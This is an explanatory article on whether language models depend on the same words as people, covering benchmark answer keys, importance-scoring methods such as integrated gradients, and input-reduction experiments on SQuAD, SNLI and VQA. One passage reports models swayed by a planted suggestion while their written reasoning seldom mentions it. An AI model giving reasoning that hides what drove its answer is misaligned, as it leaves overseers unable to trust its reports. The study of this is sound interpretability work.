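# Do language models rely on the same words as people? Evidence from question answering and text classification

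## The tasks, the systems and the question they raise

Language models are computer programs that take in text and return a label, an answer or more text. Engineers build them by supplying many examples rather than writing rules by hand. An automatic procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, often millions or billions of them, until its outputs fit the examples. Researchers then run the program on new examples and count how often its answers match people's answers. They can't tell from a good score which words in the text the program relied on, or whether a person would have relied on the same ones.

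Suppose two programs sort restaurant reviews into favourable and unfavourable. One relies on the word "superb", and the other on "Larkfield", the name of a fashionable district with many good restaurants. In a test of a thousand reviews, every favourable review happens to contain both words and no unfavourable review contains either, so both programs score 100%, as a careful person would. But when a diner writes "An hour's wait for cold soup in Larkfield", the second program calls the review favourable. The test could not reveal this flaw because none of its reviews contained one word without the other.

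### Five tasks

Much of the evidence on real models comes from five kinds of test.

In reading comprehension, a system answers a question about a given passage. For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid online workers to write 107,785 questions about passages from 536 Wikipedia articles. Each answer is a span, an unbroken stretch of the passage. For example, in a passage about precipitation falling under gravity, the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". Workers were urged to write the questions in their own words and could not copy and paste from the passage.

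In visual question answering, a system answers questions such as "How many slices of pizza are there?" about a picture instead of a passage. For *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) collected 614,163 questions about 204,721 photographs. They asked workers to write questions that any human could easily answer from the picture but that would stump an imaginary "smart robot".

*Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables* (Pasupat and Liang, 2015) introduced WikiTableQuestions, a dataset of 22,033 questions about 2,108 Wikipedia tables. One question, about a table of Summer Olympics, is "Greece held its last Summer Olympics in which year?", and the answer is 2004. Other questions require counting rows, comparing numbers or subtracting one from another. None of the tables used for testing appear in the training data.

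In natural language inference, a system is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (the "neutral" label). For example, "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport". That pair comes from the Stanford corpus SNLI, which contains 570,152 pairs. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) describe the corpus in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They showed workers the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and asked for one sentence that was definitely true of it, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The workers therefore wrote every hypothesis with its label in mind, which can leave traces of the label in the wording.

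Sentiment classification, the task in the restaurant example, is deciding whether a text expresses a good or a bad opinion. In *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) took 11,855 sentences from film reviews, cut them into 215,154 phrases and had three people rate each phrase. One of the sentences, "This film doesn't care about cleverness, wit or any other kind of intelligent humor", is negative even though "cleverness", "wit" and "intelligent" are all words of praise.

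### Correct means what people answered

The answer keys for all of these tests depend on human judgment. For SNLI, Bowman and colleagues had four more annotators label each of about a tenth of the pairs. With the original writer's label, each of these pairs had five votes, and the researchers accepted any label with at least three. All five votes agreed on 58% of these pairs. About 2% had no majority, and the researchers left those out of their experiments. Most training pairs have only the label their writer intended.

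One pair in the corpus has the premise "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" and the hypothesis "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella". Three people chose neutral, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction. A system that answers "entailment" is marked wrong, although one of the five annotators gave the same answer. Some labels also depend on a convention about whether both sentences refer to the same thing. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" if both sentences are about the same boat, but otherwise the pair is neutral. Bowman and colleagues tied each pair to a single photographed scene largely to reduce this problem.

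The other datasets settle the matter in their own ways. Agrawal and colleagues gathered ten answers to every picture question and scored a system's answer by the number $n$ of people who gave it:

$$\text{accuracy} = \min(n/3,\ 1)$$

An answer gets full marks if at least three of the ten people gave it, so two different answers to one question can both be fully correct. Pasupat and Liang kept a table question only if at least two workers agreed on its answer, which removed about 31% of the questions. *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (2015) labels Yelp reviews by the stars the reviewer gave, so the annotator is the writer, who knows how the visit went even when the text doesn't make it clear.

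Human scores on these tests also measure agreement. Rajpurkar and colleagues took one person's answer to each question and marked it against other people's answers. People scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1, a measure that gives partial credit for shared words. If one person marks "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough", the exact match is zero. Every word of the shorter answer appears in the longer one (a precision of 1), but it covers only two of the longer answer's four words, leaving out "the" (a recall of 0.5), so the F1 is 0.67. Most human "errors" on SQuAD were harmless differences like this. The human score also depends on the method used to calculate it. *NewsQA* (2016) put human F1 on SQuAD at 0.807, while Rajpurkar and colleagues put it at 0.905 on their development questions. A model that beats the human score has agreed with the recorded answers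 more often than another person does, which is impressive in its way, but the score measures only the answers.

Uncertainty in the answer key matters more as models improve. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) approvingly quotes Madaan and colleagues' observation that the "incorrect" predictions of recent models are rarely plain mistakes and mostly occur on items where people also disagree.

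Accuracy is still useful evidence, because agreement over thousands of varied questions excludes many crude rules. It doesn't exclude all of them, and how many remain depends on the test. On Yelp reviews, a model that counted words and ignored their order classified about 92% correctly. Socher and colleagues explain such results on longer texts by a few strong words, such as "awesome", that are enough to show the overall opinion. On single sentences, where one "doesn't" can reverse the meaning, accuracy had stayed at or below 80% for several years before their work.

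### From words to probabilities

Nearly all these results come from neural networks, which work on numbers, so their first step is to replace each word with a vector, a list of numbers. DrQA, the reading system that Chen, Fisch and colleagues (2017) describe in *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions*, uses ready-made vectors of 300 numbers per word. An earlier procedure computed them from a huge collection of web pages, giving similar vectors to words that appear in similar surroundings. DrQA then combines the vectors using a recurrent network, which processes the sentence in both directions and updates a running summary at every word. As a result, the vector for "bank" is different beside "river" than beside "loan".

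At the end the network computes a score $s_k$ for each possible answer $k$ and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose the scores for entailment, neutral and contradiction are 3, 1 and 0. The formula gives probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the system answers "entailment". Its confidence is the probability of that answer, about 0.84.

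A model's confidence in its answer can be misleading. *Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer* (Kazemi and Elqursh, 2017) includes the output of a system that answers questions about pictures. For the question "What color is the ball?", the system gives 0.33 to "red and white", 0.22 to "red", 0.19 to "white and red", 0.17 to "white" and 0.01 to "red, white". Its top answer gets only 0.33, though the three phrasings of that answer add up to 0.53. High confidence can mislead as well. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) warns that a network's confidence is a poor estimate of its real uncertainty, since networks can give high confidence to answers even when the input makes no sense to people.

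### Specialised systems and large language models

Feng and colleagues tested three existing systems, each built and trained for one kind of task. In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) also tested one of these, the system that answers questions about pictures, along with a system that answers questions about tables and a different reading comprehension system from the one Feng and colleagues used.

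| System | Dataset | What it chooses | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQA reader | SQuAD | the start and end of a span in the passage | 77.4 |
| BiMPM | SNLI | one of three labels | 85.7 |
| Kazemi and Elqursh's network | VQA | one of the 3,000 commonest answers | 61.6 |
| Neural Programmer | WikiTableQuestions | four operations to carry out on the table | 33.5 |

Neural Programmer's score comes from Mudrakarta and colleagues, and the others come from Feng and colleagues. These scores were at or near the best at the time. *Bilateral Multi-Perspective Matching for Natural Language Sentences* (Wang, Hamza and Florian, 2017) introduces BiMPM, which compares each word of the premise with the whole hypothesis and each word of the hypothesis with the whole premise. *Learning a Natural Language Interface with Neural Programmer* (2016) describes a system that turns a question into a short program,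 such as "find the row with the lowest score, then print the name". Neural Programmer learned to do this from only 10,000 examples.

Such a system can only do the task it was trained for. BiMPM trained on SNLI has three possible outputs and cannot answer a question about a table. Apart from its word vectors, everything it learns about language comes from the training pairs of one dataset, so any quirk of that dataset can strongly affect what it learns.

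Developers instead train a large language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text, and then train it further to follow instructions. The user describes the task in a prompt, so the same model can handle all five tasks above. The model produces an answer one word piece at a time, assigning a probability to every piece in its vocabulary at each step, so "confidence in an answer" now needs a definition, particularly when the model writes out pages of reasoning first. Models such as Google's BERT, released in 2018, came between the two generations. They learned from general text and then needed fine-tuning, a second round of training on the specific task. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) still discusses fine-tuned and prompted models separately.

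Researchers still use the old tests on newer systems. *Lost in Inference* (2024), for example, evaluates large language models on SNLI's 10,000 development pairs. But a result from 2018 does not necessarily apply to these models. A model that answers SNLI questions from a prompt was not trained only on SNLI, so it had less opportunity to learn a "Larkfield" rule peculiar to that dataset. However, its training text may have included SNLI, and general text has its own regularities that predict answers without justifying them. Higher accuracy does not show which of these possibilities is true, for the same reason that it could not distinguish the two restaurant programs.

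### Answers, words and processing

People who ask whether a model "does it the way we do" may be asking whether its answers match ours, whether its answers depend on the same words as ours, or whether it uses those words in the same way.

Suppose a model gives the answer $f(x)$ to a text $x$, and a person gives $h(x)$. Accuracy measures how often $f(x) = h(x)$ on the texts in the test. The model depends on a word in $x$ if changing or removing that word, which produces a new text $x'$, makes $f(x')$ differ from $f(x)$, and the person depends on it if $h(x')$ differs from $h(x)$. The test hardly ever includes $x'$, so a model and a person can agree on every test item and still depend on different words. If they agreed on every possible text, including altered ones, they would have to depend on the same words.

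Even then they might process the words differently. For example, given a medal table in rank order, a system might answer "most gold medals" by taking the top row and "fewest gold medals" by taking the bottom row, while a person compares the numbers in the column. When "most" is changed to "fewest", both switch to the new correct answer, so their answers match and both depend on the word "most". If the rows were shuffled, only the person would still answer correctly.

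Neural Programmer answers questions about tables by selecting operations to run on them. For "which nation earned the most gold medals?", Mudrakarta and colleagues found that it selected "first", which picks the top row. The answer was right only because the table happened to list nations by rank. On altered versions of the tables, the system's accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23%, so a fair share of its correct answers had depended on how the original tables happened to be presented.

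A model that processed words exactly as a person does would depend on the same words and give the same answers. But a model could give the same answers as people while depending on different words, and even if it depended on the same words, it might process them differently. So if a model and people depend on different words, that is evidence that they process the text differently, provided the method for finding those words is sound for both.

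## What it means for a model to rely on a word

A model relies on a word if changing or removing that word, while keeping the rest of the text the same, would change the model's output. Anyone who can run the model can check this by making the change and running it again.

Whether a model appears to rely on a word depends on how researchers change the word. If they replace "superb" with "excellent", a model that responds to any kind of praise will give the same answer, while "dreadful" may reverse it. It also depends on whether they measure the model's answer or its confidence. If removing a word lowers the model's confidence from 0.95 to 0.60 without changing its answer, the model relied on that word for part of its confidence.

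### Necessary words and sufficient words

A word is necessary for an answer if the answer changes without it, and sufficient if the answer stays the same whatever the other words are. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) measures necessity by changing only that word and counting how often the answer flips. It measures sufficiency by keeping the word fixed, letting all the others vary, and measuring how much harder the answer becomes to flip.

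A hate-speech classifier is meant to detect posts that attack people for belonging to a group. The group's name should be necessary for flagging a post, since an attack that names no group is ordinary abuse, but it should not be sufficient, since most posts that name a group are harmless. A classifier that flags every mention of the group wrongly treats the name as sufficient. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022) measures necessity and sufficiency in hate-speech classifiers to explain errors of this kind, and argues that a single "importance" score could mean either one.

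Here, a model relies on a word if the word is necessary for its answer. If either of two words in the text would be enough to produce the answer, the model may not rely on either one. Input reduction is instead used to find a small set of words that is sufficient for the answer, by repeatedly deleting the least important word as long as the answer stays the same.

### Deleting one word at a time

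An importance score is a number for each input word, meant to show how much the word contributed to the output. The simplest is leave-one-out. Let $f(y \mid x)$ be the model's confidence in its answer $y$ to the text $x$, and let $x_i$ be the $i$-th word of that text. Feng and colleagues define the word's score as

$$g(x_i) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x \text{ without } x_i)$$

If deleting "superb" lowers the model's confidence from 0.95 to 0.70, the word scores 0.25. A negative score means the model was more confident without the word.

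Leave-one-out needs a separate run of the model for every word, which is slow for long texts. A cheaper approximation uses the gradient, which measures how fast the confidence would change if one slightly altered the numbers in a word's vector $\mathbf{e}_i$. If the confidence changed at that same rate all the way down to a vector of zeros, the total fall would be

$$g(x_i) \approx \mathbf{e}_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(y \mid x)}{\partial \mathbf{e}_i}$$

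One forward pass and one backward pass through the network give this number for every word. Feng and colleagues used it in all their experiments because it picked the same words for removal as the exhaustive method.

The approximation can fail badly where the confidence has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as an input $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 for any larger $x$. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the approximate score is zero, although setting $x$ back to 0 would reduce the output to 0. Probabilities close to 1 flatten out similarly, so a very confident model can have tiny gradients for words it depends on.

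### Integrated gradients

To get round this problem, Sundararajan and colleagues add up the gradients along a path from an uninformative input, the baseline, to the real one. Mudrakarta and colleagues applied the method to question answering. Their baseline is an empty question, made of the "padding" vectors that fill unused space, and it keeps the picture, table or passage as it was. With $F$ for the probability of the system's answer, $x$ for the real input and $x'$ for the baseline, the score of the $i$-th input is

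$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

When $\alpha$ is 0 the question is empty, when it is 1 the question is complete, and when it is 0.5 every number in every word vector is halfway between its empty and complete values. The formula scores each number in a word's vector, and the word's score is the sum of those scores. In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps.

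The scores add up to the change in probability between the empty question and the real one:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = F(x) - F(x')$$

This is the fundamental theorem of calculus applied along the path. Suppose a system gives "red" a probability of 0.30 when it has only the picture, and 0.85 when it also has the question. The scores for the question words then add up to 0.55, which excludes the 0.30 that came from the picture. Mudrakarta and colleagues skipped questions where the system gave the same top answer to an empty question, because the scores are uninformative in those cases.

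### Words that back each other up and words that work together

Suppose a review contains two words of praise, "superb" and "delightful", and is otherwise neutral. A model's confidence that the review is favourable is 0.95 with both words, 0.94 with either one alone and 0.50 with neither. Leave-one-out scores each word by how much the confidence falls when only that word is deleted, so each gets 0.95 − 0.94 = 0.01. These scores make the praise look almost irrelevant, even though deleting both words lowers the confidence by 0.45. The scores are low because either word is very nearly sufficient on its own, so neither is necessary.

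One way to measure the joint effect of "superb" and "delightful" is to add the words one at a time and average each word's gain over the possible orders. If "superb" comes first, it raises the confidence from 0.50 to 0.94, a gain of 0.44. If it comes second, it adds only 0.01. Its average gain is 0.225, and so is that of "delightful", so the two add up to the full 0.45. The method comes from economics, where Shapley and Shubik used it to divide the cost of a project among its participants. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of words, because ten words already have 3,628,800 orders.

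Now take a model that recognises "not bad" as praise only when both words are present. Write $x_1 = 1$ if "not" is there and 0 if it isn't, do the same with $x_2$ for "bad", and let the output be $F = x_1 x_2$. At (1, 1) the output is 1, and removing either word makes it 0, so leave-one-out gives each word a score of 1. The scores add up to 2, twice the output there is to explain. For integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0), both inputs equal $\alpha$ along the path. The gradient for $x_1$ is $x_2$, which is $\alpha$, so the score is

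$$\int_0^1 \alpha \, d\alpha = 0.5$$

and by the same reasoning $x_2$ also gets 0.5.

The table also includes an example from Sundararajan and colleagues in which the output is the smaller of two numbers. The integrated-gradients scores for the review are based on the assumption that the model treats the two words of praise interchangeably.

| Case | Total change | Leave-one-out | Integrated gradients | Average over orders |
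|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two praising words | 0.45 | 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.225 and 0.225 | 0.225 and 0.225 |
| $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1) | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3) | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Leave-one-out measures how the model's output changes when one word is removed and the others stay, which is the model's reliance on that word. Integrated gradients and the average over orders instead measure each word's share of the total change in output from an empty text to the full one. Both methods split the credit equally between "superb" and "delightful", where either word is enough, and between "not" and "bad", where both are necessary. To tell these cases apart, one has to delete the words both separately and together.

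In the last row, integrated gradients gives $x_2$ no score because $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the path, yet setting $x_2$ to zero would take the output from 1 to 0. Mudrakarta and colleagues say, in an informal summary, that influential inputs always receive some score, but $x_2$ is an exception here. A score of zero from integrated gradients therefore doesn't prove that a model ignores a word. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) "somewhat subjective".

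These toy cases probably understate the problem, because real models combine dozens of words in ways nobody has described. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) evaluated common scoring methods and found that many did not reliably identify either necessary or sufficient features.

### Do reactions to damaged text mean anything?

The main objection to all of these methods is that they give the model inputs unlike any in its training data. Examples are the incomplete review "The soup was" and a vector halfway between padding and "superb", which doesn't represent any word. Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that an output may drop simply because the altered input differs so much from the training data.

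Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be, using photographs. Their network recognised 76.68% of intact pictures, but only 0.5% when they blanked out 90% of the pixels at random. When they trained new networks from scratch on pictures with the same damage, accuracy was 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels held enough information to recognise most pictures, so the first network's accuracy fell mainly because the damaged pictures were unlike those it had been trained on.

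Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining as a fairer way to test importance scores. Their test removes the inputs that a method ranks highest, trains a new model, and checks whether accuracy falls further than it does after random removal. Plain gradients and integrated gradients did no better than chance. However, the test measures whether the removed inputs carried information about the label, which isn't quite the same as whether the original model used them. For example, a model retrained on reviews without "superb" would learn to use "delightful" instead. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, also found that blurring an importance map improved its result in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring cannot add information about the model. Their evidence is also from images, where blurry masks remove whole objects, but they prove that the same can happen with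 other kinds of data.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, share the worry about unfamiliar inputs but think Hooker and colleagues' argument for it is too weak. They point out that when one particular trained model becomes less confident after words are replaced, the replacement is clearly the cause. Their concern is that the size of the drop may partly reflect accidents of training. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then scores each word by replacing it with a blank marker. The marker never appeared in this training, so the model's output for it depends largely on accidents such as the random numbers the model started from. Every score is calculated using that output. Readers expect importance scores to show how the model came to treat words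 as evidence, but these scores partly reflect the accidents.

I would be wrong to conclude from this that the model didn't rely on the deleted word.

The model's confidence fell when the word was deleted, so by the counterfactual definition the model relied on the word in that instance. Comparing the model with people also requires that the fall reflect how the model uses the word in ordinary text.

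The measured effect of removing a word depends even on how it is removed. Hase and colleagues tried five ways of removing words from film-review sentences and SNLI pairs. On the film reviews, replacing the words' vectors with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than replacing the same words with its mask token.

### Training with gaps, and realistic edits

Hase and colleagues address this problem by training models on text with gaps. They added a second copy of every training example, with the same label but with between 50% and 95% of its words hidden at random. This lowered accuracy on intact text by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets and raised accuracy on text with gaps by up to 22.9 points.

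Integrated gradients still did poorly on these retrained models, so unfamiliar inputs were not the method's only problem. On SNLI, keeping only the words it ranked highest lowered confidence by 33 points on average, while keeping the best of many randomly chosen sets of words lowered it by 15.

The remedy can't be applied to a model that has already been trained. It also rewards a model for giving the full text's label when it has only a few scattered words, which may create the habit that researchers hope to detect.

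Another reply is to replace words with others that leave a sensible text, rather than deleting them. Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021), in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, did this with HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. One question asks whether two films are both documentaries, and the model correctly answered "yes". Integrated gradients gave high scores to the word "documentary" in the description of each film, as if the model had compared the two. But when Ye and colleagues changed "documentary" to "romance" for one film, for the other, and for both, the model still answered "yes" every time.

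They then tested how well the scores on an original text, on their own, predict whether any such edit changed the model's answer (or, for misleading additions, whether the addition led the model to a wrong answer). The table compares always guessing the more common outcome, the best method that scores single words, and their own method, which scores pairs of words.

| Test | Commonest outcome (%) | Best single-word scores (%) | Their pair scores (%) |
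|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions, key facts swapped | 52 | 72 | 84 |
| Two-step questions, misleading sentence added | 56 | 76 | 78 |
| SQuAD, misleading sentence added | 52 | 68 | 70 |

Single-word scores did clearly better than guessing, but they gave the wrong prediction for about a quarter to a third of the texts. These figures make the methods look slightly better than they are, because the researchers chose the cut-off that worked best for each method, and the two HotpotQA tests have only 50 original questions each. It makes sense that pairs do better on yes/no questions, since the task is to compare one thing with another.

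Realistic edits are especially useful for comparing models with people because a person can answer the "romance" version of the question as easily as the original, whereas it is unclear how a person should respond to half a question. But these edits are laborious to make. Ye and colleagues wrote many of theirs by hand, and they admit that some, such as a romance film about smoking, are rather unlikely.

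### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. The highlighted "documentary" was a plausible explanation, because a person would have looked for that word, but it was not faithful.

They argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because that would require knowing how the model works, and anyone who knew that wouldn't need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can help its users without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would soon learn when to trust the model and would make better decisions, even though the highlights wouldn't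 show which words mattered.

Researchers who choose a scoring method because its highlights look sensible bias the comparison toward finding that models and people agree. They have to base the choice on how the model behaves when words change. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires faithful scores to predict the effects of a stated family of edits to within a stated tolerance. The edits must also be valid, so if they hide words, the model must have been trained on text with hidden words.

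Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any method to pass such a test everywhere, because an explanation simpler than the model must leave something out. They recommend asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. Researchers still have no agreed way to measure faithfulness. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), existing tests rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary across tasks and models.

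### Importance scores for large language models

Each word piece that a large language model writes becomes part of the input for the next. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, gives the example of a model translating "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The French words already written help the model predict "noir", but the translation contains "noir" because the English sentence contains "black". Which word scores highest depends on whether the scoring includes the words the model has already written.

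Nguyen ran integrated gradients on a small open model, OLMoE, for 120 factual questions. The model's own earlier words received 29% of the total score and the question received 25%. Most of the rest went to formatting markers. When Nguyen held the model's own words fixed and scored only the prompt, nearly half of the top five prompt words changed. Scoring the logarithm of the probability instead of the probability also reordered the words considerably.

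The sum property did not hold either. OLMoE sends each word piece to a few of its many "experts", and the choice of experts can switch abruptly along the path from baseline to input. Gradients do not reflect these switches. The typical gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change in the output was 47% to 121% of that change, depending on the number of steps. Even so, deleting words in the order of their scores had more effect than deleting them in random order for 91% of the outputs tested. The ranking is therefore informative, though doing better than random order is a weak test.

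Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, set a harder test, using prompts in which they knew which example mattered. Each prompt lists worked examples, and all but one of them fit two different rules. For instance, turning "aa" into "aaaa" could mean adding two letters or doubling the number, and only "vvv" becoming "vvvvv" shows that the rule is to add two. They tested six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and checked whether each method gave the decisive example a top score. Erasing examples one at a time generally worked best, as expected, because the rule cannot be determined without the decisive one. The size of the gradient alone often worked better than integrated gradients. Gradient methods generally did worse on larger models, and no method was reliable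 across all the tasks. Leading models are now far larger, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that integrated gradients requires a prohibitive amount of computation at a trillion parameters.

Comparisons between scoring methods can also mislead. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examined a test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its score. A method that gives higher scores overall keeps more of the text and can look better for that reason alone. When they made every method keep the same expected share of words, no method was consistently best at finding sufficient words in Llama and Mistral models. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) adds that some methods systematically favour certain words or positions, so a high score for a comma may reflect the method rather than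 the model's reliance on the comma. This bias can vary with the method, the type of model and even the random seed.

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by changing the prompt and comparing the answers. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) asked two models to judge who was at fault in descriptions of everyday conflicts. To some prompts they added a suggestion that the person describing the conflict was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5% for a DeepSeek model and from 76.2% to 72.6% for Google's Gemma 4, so both models relied on it to some extent. Yet they found explicit mentions of it in only 113 of 500 written responses from the DeepSeek model, and in at least 4 of 500 from Gemma. Someone who read only the written reasoning would usually have missed the suggestion's influence.

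## Answers that survive the removal of nearly every question word

Feng and colleagues repeatedly deleted words from questions to find out how few a model needs to keep its answer. One example uses a SQuAD passage about Nikola Tesla. John Jacob Astor IV put $100,000 into Tesla's plan for a new lighting system, but Tesla spent it on experiments in Colorado Springs. Asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the reading system DrQA correctly answered "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. When only the word "did" was left, DrQA gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

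### How input reduction works

Input reduction scores every word of the question using the gradient approximation to leave-one-out, deletes the lowest-scoring word, and runs the model on the rest. It repeats these steps, rescoring the remaining words each time, until the model's answer changes. The result is the last version that still produced the original answer, which for SQuAD means exactly the same span. The procedure doesn't use the answer key, because it compares each answer only with the model's first answer.

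Always deleting the single lowest-scoring word may not lead to the shortest remnant, so Feng and colleagues added beam search, which follows several partly reduced versions at once. At each step they allowed the deletion of any of the $k$ lowest-scoring words, where

$$k = \max(1,\ \min(5,\ L-3))$$

and $L$ is the number of words left. With eight or more words there are five candidates, with five words there are two, and with four or fewer there is only one. Any version that changes the answer drops out.

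They ran this on DrQA with SQuAD questions, on BiMPM with SNLI hypotheses, and on Kazemi and Elqursh's "Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer" model with VQA questions about pictures. They shortened only the question or hypothesis and left the passage, premise or picture whole. The shortened texts averaged 2.27 words for SQuAD, 1.50 for SNLI and 2.30 for VQA. Compared with the full text, confidence was slightly lower for SQuAD and SNLI and higher for VQA. They report similar results for sentiment classification and quiz questions, where the model has no second text or picture to use.

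Some of the remaining words make little sense as a basis for the answer. For the premise "Well dressed man and woman dancing in the street" and the hypothesis "Two man is dancing on the street", BiMPM answered "contradiction". It kept that answer when the hypothesis was reduced to "dancing", although the couple in the premise are dancing, and its confidence fell from 0.977 to 0.706. Other remaining words are sensible. When the premise described a man in a black shirt and the hypothesis had him in a blue one, the word left was "blue", which a person would also have picked.

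### A question that breaks at the first deletion

Another SQuAD passage describes where two American football teams practiced before the Super Bowl. The Panthers used San Jose State's practice facility, and the Broncos practiced at Stanford University. DrQA gives one probability for the start of its answer and another for the end. Its answer was "Stanford University" at every step below.

| Question | Confidence in start | Confidence in end |
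|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| did practice Super? | 0.40 | 0.50 |

"Broncos" is the only word that identifies the team in the question. It had the lowest score, so it was removed first, and after that nobody could tell from the remaining words which of the two places was correct.

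This first step is better evidence than the remnant "did" because it doesn't depend on a long search. Only "Broncos" was deleted, and neither the answer nor the confidence changed much. By the counterfactual definition, DrQA did not rely on "Broncos" in this question, and a person would have. A small complication is that "practiced at Stanford University" matches the broken question more closely than "used the practice facility" does, so a person who had to guess might also say Stanford. The deletion also doesn't show how DrQA would have answered if "Panthers" had replaced "Broncos".

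### People given the same fragments

To check that the fragments were useless to people, Feng and colleagues took 200 examples per task that the models had answered correctly. One group of online workers answered the originals and another answered the reduced versions. The models' accuracy on both versions was 100% by construction.

In a second test, workers saw each original with two versions cut to the same number of words, one by input reduction and one by random deletion, and said which shortened version they preferred. In the last column, 50% means no preference.

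| Task | People's score on originals | People's score on reduced versions | Preferred input reduction to random cuts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70 |
| SNLI, entailment (%) | 76.40 | 27.66 | 42.31 |
| SNLI, neutral (%) | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.64 |
| SNLI, contradiction (%) | 76.20 | 60.60 | 49.87 |
| VQA (%) | 76.11 | 40.60 | 61.60 |

People did much worse on SQuAD, VQA and entailment items but barely worse on neutral ones, probably because "neutral" is also a reasonable answer to a fragment with almost no information. Workers who chose "neutral" whenever they were baffled would do well on neutral items and badly on entailment, which fits the figures.

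Feng and colleagues write that the reduced examples lack the information to support any label, but the contradiction examples don't fit this claim well. People still got 60.60% of them right, nearly twice what guessing among three labels would give, presumably because many of the reduced examples resemble "blue". Averaged over the three labels, human accuracy on SNLI fell from 69% to 47%. That is a real gap between people and BiMPM, but a much smaller one than the "did" example suggests.

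### Overconfidence and shifting scores

Feng and colleagues trace the results partly to overconfidence. Training penalises the model by $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gives to the recorded answer. Raising $p$ from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the penalty from 0.105 to 0.010, so training continues to reward extra confidence long after the model gets the answer right. Every training question is also a proper question with an answer, so nothing in training teaches the model to be less confident on nonsense. Researchers in image recognition had already found that networks sometimes label pure noise with high confidence, and called such inputs "rubbish examples".

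DrQA's behavior does not seem to result from training for too long. Feng and colleagues ran input reduction on copies of the model saved after each pass through the training data, and the earlier copies gave similar results. They also argue against the usual fix for overconfidence, which rescales all of a model's confidences together until they match its accuracy, because it does not specifically address the model's confidence on fragments.

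Overconfidence explains the 0.91 confidence better than it explains why the answer stayed the same. Input reduction stops when the top answer changes, however low the confidence falls, and in the Broncos example it accepted a fragment on which DrQA's confidence had dropped to 0.40 and 0.50. A perfectly calibrated model might give "Colorado Springs experiments" a low probability when the question is reduced to "did" and still have no better guess.

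Their other explanation concerns heatmaps, which colour each word by its importance score. One question asked which company won free advertisement due to a contest run by QuickBooks. Input reduction removed only the least important word at each step, but this still changed which words scored as important. After it removed "contest", "advertisement" had the highest leave-one-out score in the question. After it also removed "QuickBooks", "advertisement" had the lowest score and was removed next.

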